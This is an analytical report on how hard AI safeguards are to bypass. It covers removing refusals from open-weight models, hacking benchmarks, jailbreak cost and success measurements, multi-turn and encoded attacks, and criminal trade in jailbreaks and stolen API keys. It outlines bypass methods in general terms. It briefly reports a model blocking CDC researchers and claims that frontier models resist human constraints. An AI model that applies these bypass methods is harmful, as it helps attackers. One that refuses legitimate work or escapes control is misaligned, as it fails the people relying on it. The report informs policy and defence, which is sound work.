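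### Whose idea of harm

Governments also disagree about what a safeguard is for. American companies mostly design safeguards to keep chatbots from helping with weapons, hacking and similar harms. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, also require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites subversion of the state or damages national unity. A user in China who talks a chatbot into discussing the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown has bypassed a safeguard that the law requires. In most democracies the same conversation is protected speech, and many people would consider the safeguard censorship.

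Developers can openly remove this kind of safeguard from an open-weight model. In February 2025 the American search company Perplexity published R1 1776, a version of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 that it had retrained to answer questions on subjects China censors. Few people outside China would consider this retraining a misuse of the model.

CAISI has measured how much political control remains in such models. In November 2025 it put politically sensitive questions to Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In Chinese, the model's answers agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points, compared with only 7% in English and even less in Spanish and Arabic. The score measures agreement with official positions, not refusals, and a model could pick up those positions from ordinary Chinese text without anyone training it to censor. CAISI is also an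 agency of a rival government, but bias would not easily explain the difference between languages, because CAISI used the same method for each.

If an international agreement on jailbreaks required governments to punish "bypassing AI safeguards", China could apply the rule to dissidents. An agreement would therefore have to name the harms it covers, such as attacks on power grids, and exclude political speech.

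### Why safeguards come off downloaded models

When someone runs a model without going through its provider, the only safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests. A company that rents out computers can close a customer's account, but the customer can move the same weights to another company or run them privately, perhaps without the original developer ever knowing.

The owner of a copy can also change the weights to undo the model's training to refuse. Further training on a modest set of examples can teach the model to comply, and a method called abliteration suppresses the internal pattern that produces refusals. These methods work because safety training mostly changes whether a model answers and leaves its knowledge in place. The owner can also retry a refused request as many times as they like. When DeepSeek V4 Pro refused some of the UK institute's hacking tasks,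 the testers repeated the requests a few times until it complied.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with its refusal training intact, so a determined user could get at least as much help from the model as CAISI did. CAISI gave it 30 plainly malicious hacking requests, first directly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. GLM-5.2 refused most of them both ways, and the jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten multi-step tasks that involved building working exploits, with no stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether those answers were correct.

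The successor, GLM-5.3, did worse in Anthropic's tests. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits if customers think open models are dangerous. However, even blocking every attempt would have meant little, because users can remove GLM-5.3's refusals.

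### What the tests found about ability

The ability to remove a model's safeguards matters only if the model can do something dangerous, so governments have concentrated on testing hacking ability. In CAISI's main test, ExploitBench, a model is given 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages. It has to build the most powerful exploit it can for each flaw, and a program runs each exploit to see what it achieves. GLM-5.2 earned 21% of the available marks, Opus 4.8 38%, GPT-5.5 41% and Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview 57%. CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards for this comparison, so the scores reflect the models' underlying ability rather than what an ordinary customer gets.

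In July, CAISI and the UK institute jointly tested Moonshot's larger Kimi K3. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) reports that it performed better than GLM-5.2 but well below the best American models. Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and never achieved arbitrary code execution, the most serious outcome, in which the attacker can run any program on the target. The best models achieved it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The testers also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

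GLM-5.3, which Z.ai released in August, narrowed the gap in exploit-writing. Japan's AI Safety Institute concluded on October 2 that advanced exploit-writing had spread to open-weight models only to a limited extent. On October 30 it published new results, described in Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *Chinese open AI GLM-5.3 more than doubles its predecessor's attack-code ability* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored 8.34 out of 16 on ExploitBench, compared with 5.22 for Opus 4.8 and 3.37 for GLM-5.2. It achieved arbitrary code execution on seven flaws.

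The Japanese institute nearly published the opposite result, which would have led a government that relied on it to think a dangerous model was harmless. GLM-5.3 scored 0.61 in the first run, far below its predecessor. The testers found from the records that the model had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 tasks. They changed three settings that controlled how the model's earlier reasoning was passed back to it, and the score rose almost fourteenfold.

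That is a good reason to distrust a low score from any single laboratory. Another reason to distrust CAISI's scores is that it belongs to the department that imposed the June controls and has an interest in American models looking better. The evidence so far supports its numbers. CAISI and the Japanese institute both gave GLM-5.2 about 21%. For GLM-5.3, CAISI reported about 9.8 out of 16, above Z.ai's own figure of about 8.7. However, CAISI took the best of three attempts at each task, while the Japanese testers allowed only one.

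ExploitBench has limits that apply to every model. The software flaws it uses are public, so a model may have seen their solutions in training, and the test doesn't measure whether a model can find new ones. An exploit that works on V8 alone would still have to get through the browser's other protections. The simulated network has no defenders or alarms. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) describes a harder set of simulations by the security firm Irregular, in which GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model.

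### How far behind, and at what cost

Testers usually measure the remaining gap between open and closed models in months, by finding the closed model that performed about as well as a new open one and comparing their release dates. Digital Today reports that CAISI estimated a gap of about eight months for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, across nine benchmarks in five subjects. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months for GLM-5.3.

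| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability | About 8 months | CAISI, in Digital Today |
| GLM-5.2 | General ability | About 6 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | Hacking benchmarks | About 4 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2 | 70 short hacking tasks | 4 months | UK AI Security Institute |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 months | UK AI Security Institute |
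| GLM-5.3 | Hacking index | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

The UK institute had measured a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so it concluded that the gap was narrowing. Epoch's later figure suggests the narrowing may not have continued. The two groups use different tests, and closed models made a large jump in April with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. There is much clearer evidence that open models are improving than that they are catching up.

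Open models also seem closest to the frontier on the easier parts of hacking. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) describes tests by two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, in which GLM-5.2 matched leading American models at investigating incidents and finding vulnerabilities. CAISI found it well behind at turning flaws into working attacks. These results are compatible with each other and with Anthropic's finding in June that an older Kimi model could identify the same flaws as a jailbroken Fable.

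Anyone can download an open-weight model, but not everyone has the hardware to run one at home. *From Technological Change to Global Governance* (Zhou Li, 2026) gives GLM-5.3's size as 743 billion parameters. Stored at one byte each, they fill 743 gigabytes of memory, which requires at least six of Nvidia's H200 data-centre chips. Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, needs almost four times as much memory. These models use only a small part of their parameters for each word (about 40 billion for GLM-5.3), which saves computing time but not memory.

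Renting the hardware, or paying a company that already runs the model, is cheap. At the developers' list prices, a long run on the UK institute's simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. The Japanese institute estimated that GLM-5.3's attempts at all 41 ExploitBench tasks cost $679, or under $17 per task. Some attackers avoid paying by running open models on cloud computers they have broken into. Cost therefore keeps out casual users who want a private copy, but a criminal group or an intelligence service could easily afford it.

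### Whether hosted safeguards still matter

If an open model can already do a task, a hosted model's refusal to do it gives little protection against a capable attacker. Four days after the US government cut off Fable, Z.ai released GLM-5.2. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's hacking abilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, Anthropic's model from February. After that release, the controls could deny attackers only the abilities Fable had beyond that level.

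That difference was large, however, and it matters to attackers. In July the best closed models could take over the target on about half of the ExploitBench flaws, while the best open model tested could not do so on any. Hosted safeguards were the main barrier keeping criminals from that ability. They also do some good against misuse that open models could assist, because many people who want to misuse a chatbot will not set up a server, and a provider that sees their requests can ban or report them.

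Above that level, the safeguards give defenders time. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave it to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, as Fasano and colleagues report. GLM-5.3, which has somewhat similar exploit-building abilities, was due to be available for download by late August. That gave defenders four to five months to fix vulnerabilities before attackers could run such a model without safeguards.

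The length of this head start depends on who gets access. According to AI Frontiers, the EU got Mythos about two months after the first American organizations, so European defenders lost nearly half of the head start. The June order then interrupted their access again. The best practical argument for the European position is that keeping strong models away from attackers works only while defenders are using the time, and American restrictions gave allied defenders less of that time.

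The same reasoning makes a permanent restriction hard to defend. If open models reach today's frontier in about six months, a safeguard that was essential in April may mostly inconvenience defenders by November. Developers would have to keep moving their safeguards to the newest abilities, as Anthropic says it intends to do for finding vulnerabilities. This conclusion applies only to hacking, because the UK institute warns against extending its results to other abilities. A six-month gap in hacking is weak evidence of the size of the gap in biology, where nobody can protect the public by installing a patch.

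### What Chinese developers and officials say

Z.ai announced in August that it would hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Baptista and Chen report that the company added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, and trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Only the training is sure to stay with a downloaded copy, and users can undo it. Still, by delaying the release, a company known for openness acknowledged that publishing weights can be dangerous.

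Z.ai defended the release by criticizing Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos. It argued that small security teams and volunteer maintainers of open-source software should also have advanced defensive tools, and that a few companies with closed models should not control those tools. Many Europeans would agree, and Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can help defenders. But attackers got GLM-5.3 on the same day as defenders, so defenders who had lacked access to Mythos got no head start.

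Chinese commentators tend to present open weights as a national strength. Zhou writes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai have broken through together by combining low prices with open weights, which challenges an American business model that depends on keeping models closed. Zhou also cites a test of reasoning about software flaws on which GLM-5.3 beat Mythos 5, a better result for GLM-5.3 than one would expect from the government tests.

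Official writing now expresses more concern about the technology itself. In November Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026). The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an "intelligence explosion" could produce goals conflicting with human ones and even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026).

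Qing also connects open tools with misuse. The essay describes criminals using open-source tools to mass-produce false content, AI-driven attacks on water and electricity systems in several cities, and flaws in widely used open-source models that harmed companies in dozens of countries. It doesn't name the incidents, so they are hard to check. Qing attributes part of the damage to countries' different rules for reporting flaws, which is an argument for coordinating disclosure across borders.

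Qing never proposes limits on releasing weights. Qing lists open-source sharing among the forms of cooperation stalled by geopolitical rivalry, and attacks unnamed countries for repeated unilateral export controls. The proposed remedies include shared tools for detecting risks, firm "red lines", and keeping AI always under human control, with cooperation starting on less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. China has an obvious reason not to restrict open weights, since its companies win users abroad by releasing them. But red lines have little effect on a model that anyone can copy and retrain, and Qing doesn't explain how a government would enforce them.

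## How hard current safeguards are to bypass

By December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it had tested. Safeguards can still make an attack take longer and cost more. Tests from 2025 and 2026 suggest that the added time and cost are large for the best-defended models and topics, and close to zero for some others.

### Minutes and hours

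The Institute's testers pose as attackers, and they count a universal jailbreak only if the answers it gets are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards.

The AI Security Institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for the older system and more than seven hours for the newer one, about 40 times as long. This result covers only two unnamed systems, on one of the subjects that companies defend best, so it does not show a trend across the industry. The British government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, makes it sound like one by describing a rise "between model generations".

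The two times also measure different work. The expert only had to find and apply an already public weakness for the older system, but had to invent a technique for the newer one. Making public jailbreaks useless still helps, because people without expertise depend on them. The Institute expects a novice to take far longer than an expert to develop a similar attack.

How hard a model is to jailbreak depends about as much on the subject of the request as on the model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by FAR.AI, a member of the UK institute's red team says one model took about 5 hours to jailbreak on biological misuse and about 10 minutes on other harmful subjects. One reason is that when a subject has few harmless uses, companies can block more requests about it without annoying many customers. Safeguards also vary by company. Among very recent models, the institute found that basic,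 widely available jailbreaks worked on some, while others took specialists many hours to jailbreak.

### Results from 2026

The Institute's results from 2026 mostly concern hacking. In six hours, the Institute developed a jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, including multi-step agent tasks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify how well the final version worked.

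OpenAI reports that the Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in each of several rounds of testing before GPT-5.6 launched, often within hours, and that some worked for long tasks such as finding flaws and building exploits. The testers could read the reasoning of the model that checks for dangerous content, knew the exact wording of the rules, and could immediately see how the classifiers had labelled each attempt. Criminals have none of this help and would probably need much longer. OpenAI worked to block each jailbreak the Institute reported, but the Institute expects that more testing would turn up similar ones.

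FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* calculates what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The researchers broke known jailbreaks into parts, wrote a program that recombines the parts, and sent several hundred thousand prompts to four models. An attacker with the same program would have spent $58 to find a jailbreak for Grok 4.5 that worked in every subject tested, and $24 to find one for hacking alone. The researchers found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest GPT-5.6 model, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000, if one exists.

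FAR.AI found nothing for GPT-5.6, although the UK testers had succeeded in every round. This may be because the UK testers were experts with inside information, and because OpenAI had already worked on the jailbreaks they reported. FAR.AI's headline prices assume a low-effort attacker, and FAR.AI says that expertise increased the number of universal jailbreaks found about tenfold for some models. The best safeguards therefore seem strong against someone running standard tools and considerably weaker against specialists. A criminal group could easily afford $14,000, but that figure is a minimum for one search method, so spending it would not guarantee a jailbreak.

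OpenAI says that its next large model, GPT-6 Astra, is much harder to jailbreak. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the share of a fixed set of jailbreak prompts that each model safely refused:

| Kind of harmful request | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 85.8% | 97.3% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 81.3% | 98.2% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 89.5% | 94.7% |
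| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 90.5% | 98.3% |
| Hacking | 59.0% | 79.8% | 91.5% |

The jump in biology from 5.8% to 97.3% exaggerates the improvement, because OpenAI used prompts designed to defeat its earlier models. The new scores are better evidence, partly because half the prompts came from an attacking program that OpenAI had not used in training Astra, so the model can't simply have learned to recognize that program's tricks. About one hacking prompt in twelve got past Astra's refusals in the test, which left out the classifiers that protect the public version.

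Four private red-teaming organizations found no jailbreak of Astra that met OpenAI's criteria, which require a jailbreak to unblock forbidden behaviour without ruining the model's performance. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help build exploits, and OpenAI then added defences against them. Astra's account of jailbreak testing includes no result from the UK institute, unlike the card for GPT-5.6, so there is no figure for Astra to compare with the six hours for GPT-5.5.

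SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards on refused 82.9% of the requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

In July 2026, researchers at Cisco, which sells security products, got ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to give information about biological weapons within five turns by gradually steering the conversation around the models' restrictions. Constantin (2026), in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, reports success rates of up to 88%.

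How alarming that number is depends on what Cisco counted as a success. An 88% success rate in getting "information about biological weapons" would be alarming if the information was a working method of production, but would hardly matter if it was an encyclopedia's summary of Cold War programmes. It's also unclear whether the 88% refers to biology at all, because it matches the highest rate in a more general report that Cisco had published in May.

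*Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) compares single-prompt attacks with attacks carried out over longer conversations. Conley and Chang tested 15 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI, using roughly 30,000 single prompts and nearly 7,000 conversational attacks, according to Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*. Single prompts succeeded between 2.2% and 64.9% of the time, depending on the model. Conversational attacks succeeded between 7.9% and 88.3% of the time, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe* (2026).

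Some of that increase probably comes from having more tries. An attacker who sent five unrelated prompts, each with a 2.2% chance of success, would succeed at least once about 10.5% of the time (1 − 0.978⁵), which is more than the lowest rate Cisco found for conversations. But extra tries alone would raise every model's rate without changing their ranking. Conley and Chang found that the ranking did change, so some models seem particularly weak against gradual persuasion. A buyer who compared models only on single prompts could choose one that is easier to jailbreak over a conversation.

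Constantin also notes that Claude blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention during a hantavirus outbreak, a drawback that attack success rates do not measure.

### Why success rates cannot be compared

Large tests produce thousands of answers, too many for experts to read, so researchers use software to decide which jailbreaks worked. Early studies looked for a standard refusal phrase at the start of the answer and counted everything else as a success, including nonsense. Newer evaluators are better but define success differently. JailbreakRadar counts an answer as a success if it is relevant and gives any part of the requested information, even inside a story. StrongReject scores how specific and convincing the answer is. JADES divides the harmful request into smaller questions and checks how well the answer deals with each.

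*An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six evaluators' verdicts with human judgments of the same answers. In one set of 330 answers that were not refusals, human readers judged 73 to be successful jailbreaks. Mu's percentages imply that JADES, the most accurate evaluator, would report 77 successes, 10 of them wrongly. JailbreakBench would report 85, 30 of them wrongly, and miss 18 real ones.

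These totals are close only because the errors partly cancel out, which would not happen with a well-defended model. Suppose such a model gives 1,000 answers that are not refusals, of which only 20 are actually harmful. With the error rates from Mu's test, JADES would count about 57 successes and JailbreakBench about 130. Both counts are far too high, and the second is more than twice the first. Published success rates may therefore be least reliable for the best-defended models, although evaluators make fewer mistakes when a model plainly refuses.

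The answers Mu used came from older models such as GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, so the exact error rates may not apply to current models. The team that built JADES also built one of the two sets of answers, but JADES also did best on the other set, which a competing team built.

Results from different papers would not be comparable even with a perfect evaluator, because researchers choose different harmful requests, allow different numbers of tries, and test with or without the classifiers. Gray Swan's 1.4% for GPT-6.2 Astra is the chance that a single attempt gets help with chemical weapons, while the highest rate in Cisco's May report is for a whole conversation with the weakest of 15 models. The difference between these rates does not measure how much safeguards have improved. Comparisons within one test, such as FAR.AI's comparison of four models under the same attacks, are much more informative.

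### The jailbreak tax

A jailbroken model may comply with a request but perform the task badly. If a prompt hides the request in a code or a complicated story, the model has to interpret the disguise as well as answer the question. Researchers call the resulting loss of ability the jailbreak tax. A large tax would help defenders, since an attacker who got past the safeguards would reach only a weakened model.

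*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much 28 jailbreaks reduced the performance of five Claude models. Most of the jailbreaks came from experienced red-teamers, including government testers and people in Anthropic's bounty programme. The researchers used five multiple-choice benchmarks, mostly on biology, in place of harmful requests. They tested each model with and without a jailbreak, tried ten ways of asking the questions, and kept the best score for each jailbreak.

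The smallest model, Haiku 4.5, lost an average of 20.4 percentage points, or 33.1% of its normal score. The most capable, Opus 4.6, lost 7.1 points, or 7.7%, when set to think for as long as possible. Much of the difference comes from the 19 jailbreaks that disguise the request in a code, which weaker models often could not decode.

The tax was higher for questions that require reasoning. Across all the models, scores fell by an average of 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that relied most on memory. In a preliminary experiment with some of the jailbreaks, a version of Opus 4.6 without refusal training lost 40% on an agentic task. This suggests jailbreaks might cripple a long cyberattack even if they barely affect a factual answer.

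An attacker can choose a jailbreak that reduces the model's ability less than the average jailbreak does. OpenAI used a hacking benchmark called CyberGym to test the best universal jailbreak that its automated search had found for GPT-5.6. With blocking switched off, the jailbroken model completed 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without the jailbreak, so any protection against this jailbreak had to come from blocking. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model at first completed 10.0%, and after OpenAI added further defences it completed none. Zhu and colleagues also found that the strongest automated attack got past Anthropic's deployed classifiers almost every time and reduced the models' ability very little.

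Zhu and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on the tax to argue that a model is safe to release. They all work at Anthropic, which would benefit from the opposite conclusion, so their finding is more credible than a reassuring one would have been.

### Other languages

Attackers could also disguise a request by writing it in a language that the company's safety team rarely works in. The UK AI Security Institute has warned that a strong model may understand text that its classifier does not. The experiments on the jailbreak tax support this warning, because Opus 4.5 could decode text that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Models can also behave quite differently from one language to another, as CAISI found when it asked Kimi K2 Thinking political questions in Chinese and English.

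It is harder to say how much this weakens current safeguards, because the UK institute's hours, FAR.AI's prices and Cisco's ranges are not broken down by language, and Mu's answers were all in English. If the software that judges jailbreaks is also worse in other languages, even a multilingual test could give wrong results. In June 2026 the UK institute (AISI) published a benchmark that covers five languages in text and speech, but it tests whether AI systems disclose that they are AI when asked.

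A regulator in Kenya or Indonesia therefore shouldn't assume that results from English tests apply to local users. A classifier that handles a language poorly could let more harmful requests through, block more harmless ones, or both. Anyone can also translate a request into that language and translate the answer back, so the language with the weakest safeguards may determine how well a model is protected everywhere. Governments could check fairly cheaply how well safeguards work in their own languages by translating the same harmful and harmless requests and having native speakers grade the answers.

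### What the tests leave out

Most jailbreak tests measure how hard it is to find a prompt that works, but not whether the provider would close the attacker's account during the search. An ordinary customer who sent hundreds of thousands of harmful prompts, as FAR.AI did, would risk losing the account long before finishing. If a search took 10,000 failed prompts and the provider closed each account after 20 failures, the attacker would need 500 accounts. Even at a dollar each, the accounts would cost $500, more than eight times the cost of the $58 search that broke Grok 4.5.

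That calculation assumes the provider notices the failures. How much bans and monitoring add depends on how many harmful requests an account typically makes before the provider closes it, and how quickly the same person returns with another account. Developers can measure the first from their own records and could publish it without helping attackers. Tests can also make attacks look harder than they are, because testers have limited time, while a criminal group can keep looking for months and share what it finds.

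The tests also provide little evidence about whether an answer would help a real attacker. The Institute cautions that its measure of how often a model complies does not show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it. In a separate Institute study of the second question, people without a scientific background who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory procedure for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (the 95% range was 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that would mean about 34% of the AI group did. This is substantial uplift in writing a procedure, but it does not show that people could carry the procedure out in a laboratory. OpenAI assumes that a novice trying to make a biological weapon would need repeated, tailored help with mistakes, so frequent refusals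 and bans could stop someone who had already got one good answer.

Anthropic says that Fable 5 with its classifiers on is about as good at hacking as Opus 4.8, the model that answers flagged requests. Someone who jailbreaks Fable therefore gains only the difference in ability between the two models, which is small for a simple flaw and could be large for a difficult exploit.

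## Where jailbreaks and stolen access are traded

A criminal can avoid the hours an expert spends finding a jailbreak by buying one that works, and can avoid paying for the model by using someone else's account. Stolen and resold access is cheap and easy to find, though buyers often get less than they paid for. Working jailbreaks are scarcer than sellers claim, and they seldom work for long.

### From free prompts to criminal chatbots

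Jailbreaks have circulated online for years. At first, users copied a prompt from a forum and pasted it into a chatbot to see if it worked. Stevens's *New Bitsight Research Shows AI Abuse Is Moving Beyond the Jailbreak Prompt* reports that these prompts were mostly unverified and often failed.

By 2023, sellers were offering whole chatbots for crime, and one of the best known was WormGPT. *Malla* (2024), the first systematic study of these services, covered nine underground marketplaces and found that the services multiplied rapidly between April and October 2023. Few of the sellers seem to have built their own model. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) summarizes the same research as covering 212 services that ran on only eight underlying systems. The services could produce basic exploit code.

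A chatbot is also easier to sell than a prompt. A seller can't prove that a prompt works without showing it, and a buyer who has seen it can use it for free and pass it on. A seller who hides the prompt behind a website can charge for every use and replace the prompt when the developer blocks it.

### The forums since 2024

The best academic evidence on the current trade comes from a Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. Hughes and colleagues picked out 97,895 discussions that mentioned AI and began between November 2022 and December 2025, and read about 3,200 of them closely. Until late 2024, developers advertised new criminal chatbots on most of the major forums, and many users asked for free access. Hardly anyone discussed whether the chatbots were useful. Since then, working jailbreaks have become hard to find and usually last a few days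 to a week.

Hughes and colleagues partly credit safeguards. They also found that AI coding tools helped unskilled users little compared with the ready-made attack scripts that criminals already share. Skilled users mostly chose ordinary commercial products over ones made for criminals, and used them for routine programming.

The study covers the everyday cybercrime underground, not organized crime or state-backed actors, and people with a valuable jailbreak may prefer to sell it privately. It found no AI subject with more than 100 new discussions in a month, but its counts by subject are probably too low because the sorting software could not assign a subject to 43.7% of the discussions in six forum sections devoted to AI.

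Bitsight, a security company, surveyed underground activity from July 2025 to July 2026 and found people exchanging jailbreaks on forums, in Telegram channels and private messages, and on the code-hosting site GitHub. One forum post offering a free ChatGPT jailbreak had been up since 2023. Some users had moved from single prompts to routines that try several models and retry after a refusal. Bitsight's *From Jailbreaks to Agentic Attacks* adds that criminals increasingly want private prompts, uncensored models, API access and stolen credentials.

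Bitsight sells threat monitoring, so it benefits if the survey alarms customers, and Stevens gives no prices, seller counts or success rates. The survey is better evidence that people want jailbreaks than that they can get good ones. It is compatible with the Cambridge findings, since a forum can carry many jailbreaks that no longer work.

A jailbreak that lasts a week is long enough to write a batch of fraudulent emails or a piece of malicious software, but a business that depends on jailbreaks has to keep finding new ones. Criminals can avoid this search by using open-weight models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) identified 11,598 uncensored models, many of them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. It also found 32 listings related to such models on three underground forums. Some listings included instructions for building a substitute for WormGPT, and anyone who follows them doesn't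 need to buy a jailbreak.

### Trim's attack tool

The most publicized seller of 2026 is a Russian-speaking forum member known as Trim. *How One Threat Actor Turned Frontier AI Into an Offensive Platform* (Maor, 2026) describes how Trim went from teaching to trying to run a business. Maor heads threat intelligence at Cato Networks, which sells network security.

On March 13, 2026, Trim joined a Russian-language cybercrime forum and posted a free guide to six ways of bypassing Claude Opus's safeguards. Trim claimed to depend on these methods for income and said that one of them worked "in 90% of cases". On June 21, Trim returned with AI Pentest Checker, a program that scans a website for weaknesses and produces a report in under ten minutes. According to Trim, a jailbroken Claude Opus 4.8 handled the most serious weaknesses, the open-weight Chinese model GLM-5 wrote the reports on how to exploit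 them, and fourteen conventional scanning tools did the remaining work.

Trim gave the first 50 testers free access and looked for partners who could help make money from the tool. Maor calls the tool "commercially deployed", which seems too strong, because the article mentions no price, paying customer or victim. Mascellino (2026), in *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform*, also describes Trim as selling a commercial platform, but relies on Cato's research and reports no independent check. Mascellino dates the first post to March 31, which differs from the date Maor gives.

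Maor reports what Trim wrote on the forum and does not describe any test of the tool. Another forum member posted a detailed reply confirming the jailbreak methods, which is some evidence that they worked in March. Trim also linked to a public gallery of scans. The gallery might show that the program ran, but not that Claude did the work Trim credited to it, or that this work required a jailbreak. Scanning a website has both legitimate and malicious uses, and the conventional tools can do much of it without AI.

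Maor also strongly emphasizes Trim's claim to have adapted a leaked Fable 5 system prompt, arguing that an attacker who knows a model's exact rules can design requests around them. Knowing the rules can help, but attackers don't need a leak because Anthropic publishes its system prompts. Trim's tool used Opus 4.8, so the claim isn't evidence that anyone had turned Fable into an attack tool.

Trim's advice suggests that the jailbreaks were not fully reliable. In the March guide, Trim recommended other models for requests that Claude still refused. The last was a version of GLM-5 without refusals, run on a rented server at $3 an hour, which comes to $24 for an eight-hour day or about $2,200 for a month of continuous use. Prices like these limit how much anyone should pay for a jailbreak of a hosted model, unless the task is too hard for the open model.

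The guide also told readers where to buy a Claude API key for $4. The low price suggests that the key would soon stop working, had a low spending limit or was being sold to many people at once. It is also possible that the key did not give access to Claude at all.

### Where cheap access comes from

The fullest account of the trade in stolen access is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026). Anthropic can see the traffic on stolen keys, but it has an interest in warning customers away from unofficial sellers. The company stresses that thieves took the keys from its customers and did not break into its systems.

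Most commonly, customers leak the keys by accident. A programmer who connects an app to Claude may leave the key in the app's installation file, on a website or in code published on GitHub. Thieves search for these mistakes automatically. One French-speaking operator downloaded 1.8 million Android apps and scanned them for keys and passwords of all kinds. Thieves then check which ones work and grade them by resale value.

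Many thieves sell stolen API keys to brokers, who supply resellers. A reseller offers customers what looks like an ordinary discounted API and sends their requests through the stolen keys, replacing each key when its allowance runs out. Customers may not know the access is stolen. Some are hackers who use it for attacks, while others may want a cheaper chatbot or live where the provider doesn't sell access.

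Other thieves steal credentials directly from people looking for a discount. Anthropic describes thieves who used fake websites to offer cheap access to several companies' models and persuaded visitors to install programs imitating Claude Code and similar tools. The programs collected every password and active login on the visitor's computer. If a victim reset an account, the program collected the new login too. The thieves then sold the credentials to real resellers.

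Resellers can also exploit free access without stealing anyone's key. *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies 513 open-source projects that turn free chatbots into APIs for other software. The projects drew on 64 services, most often the free web versions of DeepSeek, Gemini, Qwen and ChatGPT. About a fifth of the routes they used to reach these services could choose or rotate among several accounts, which lets an operator combine their free allowances. One project turned the restaurant chain Chipotle's customer-service chatbot into a coding assistant.

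People created 93% of these projects in 2026. That figure may exaggerate the growth, because older projects that stopped working may have disappeared from GitHub. But many people clearly want the software, since users had marked the most popular project as a favourite more than 75,000 times. Almost every provider forbids at least some of these practices. The study does not show how many users had criminal purposes, and most may only have wanted to save money.

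### What a stolen key is worth

Anthropic says that a stolen key gives its holder three things. The first is something to sell, because brokers and resellers already trade keys. The thief did not pay for the computing behind the key, so any price above the cost of finding it is profit. A reseller can charge far less than the provider and still make money.

Whoever holds a stolen key also gets free computing, which matters more now that attackers run agents that may send thousands of requests during one operation. Anthropic found an extortion group using one victim's key for about three weeks. If an attacker used $200 worth of computing a day for that long, the key's owner would lose $4,200. A political hacker ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys.

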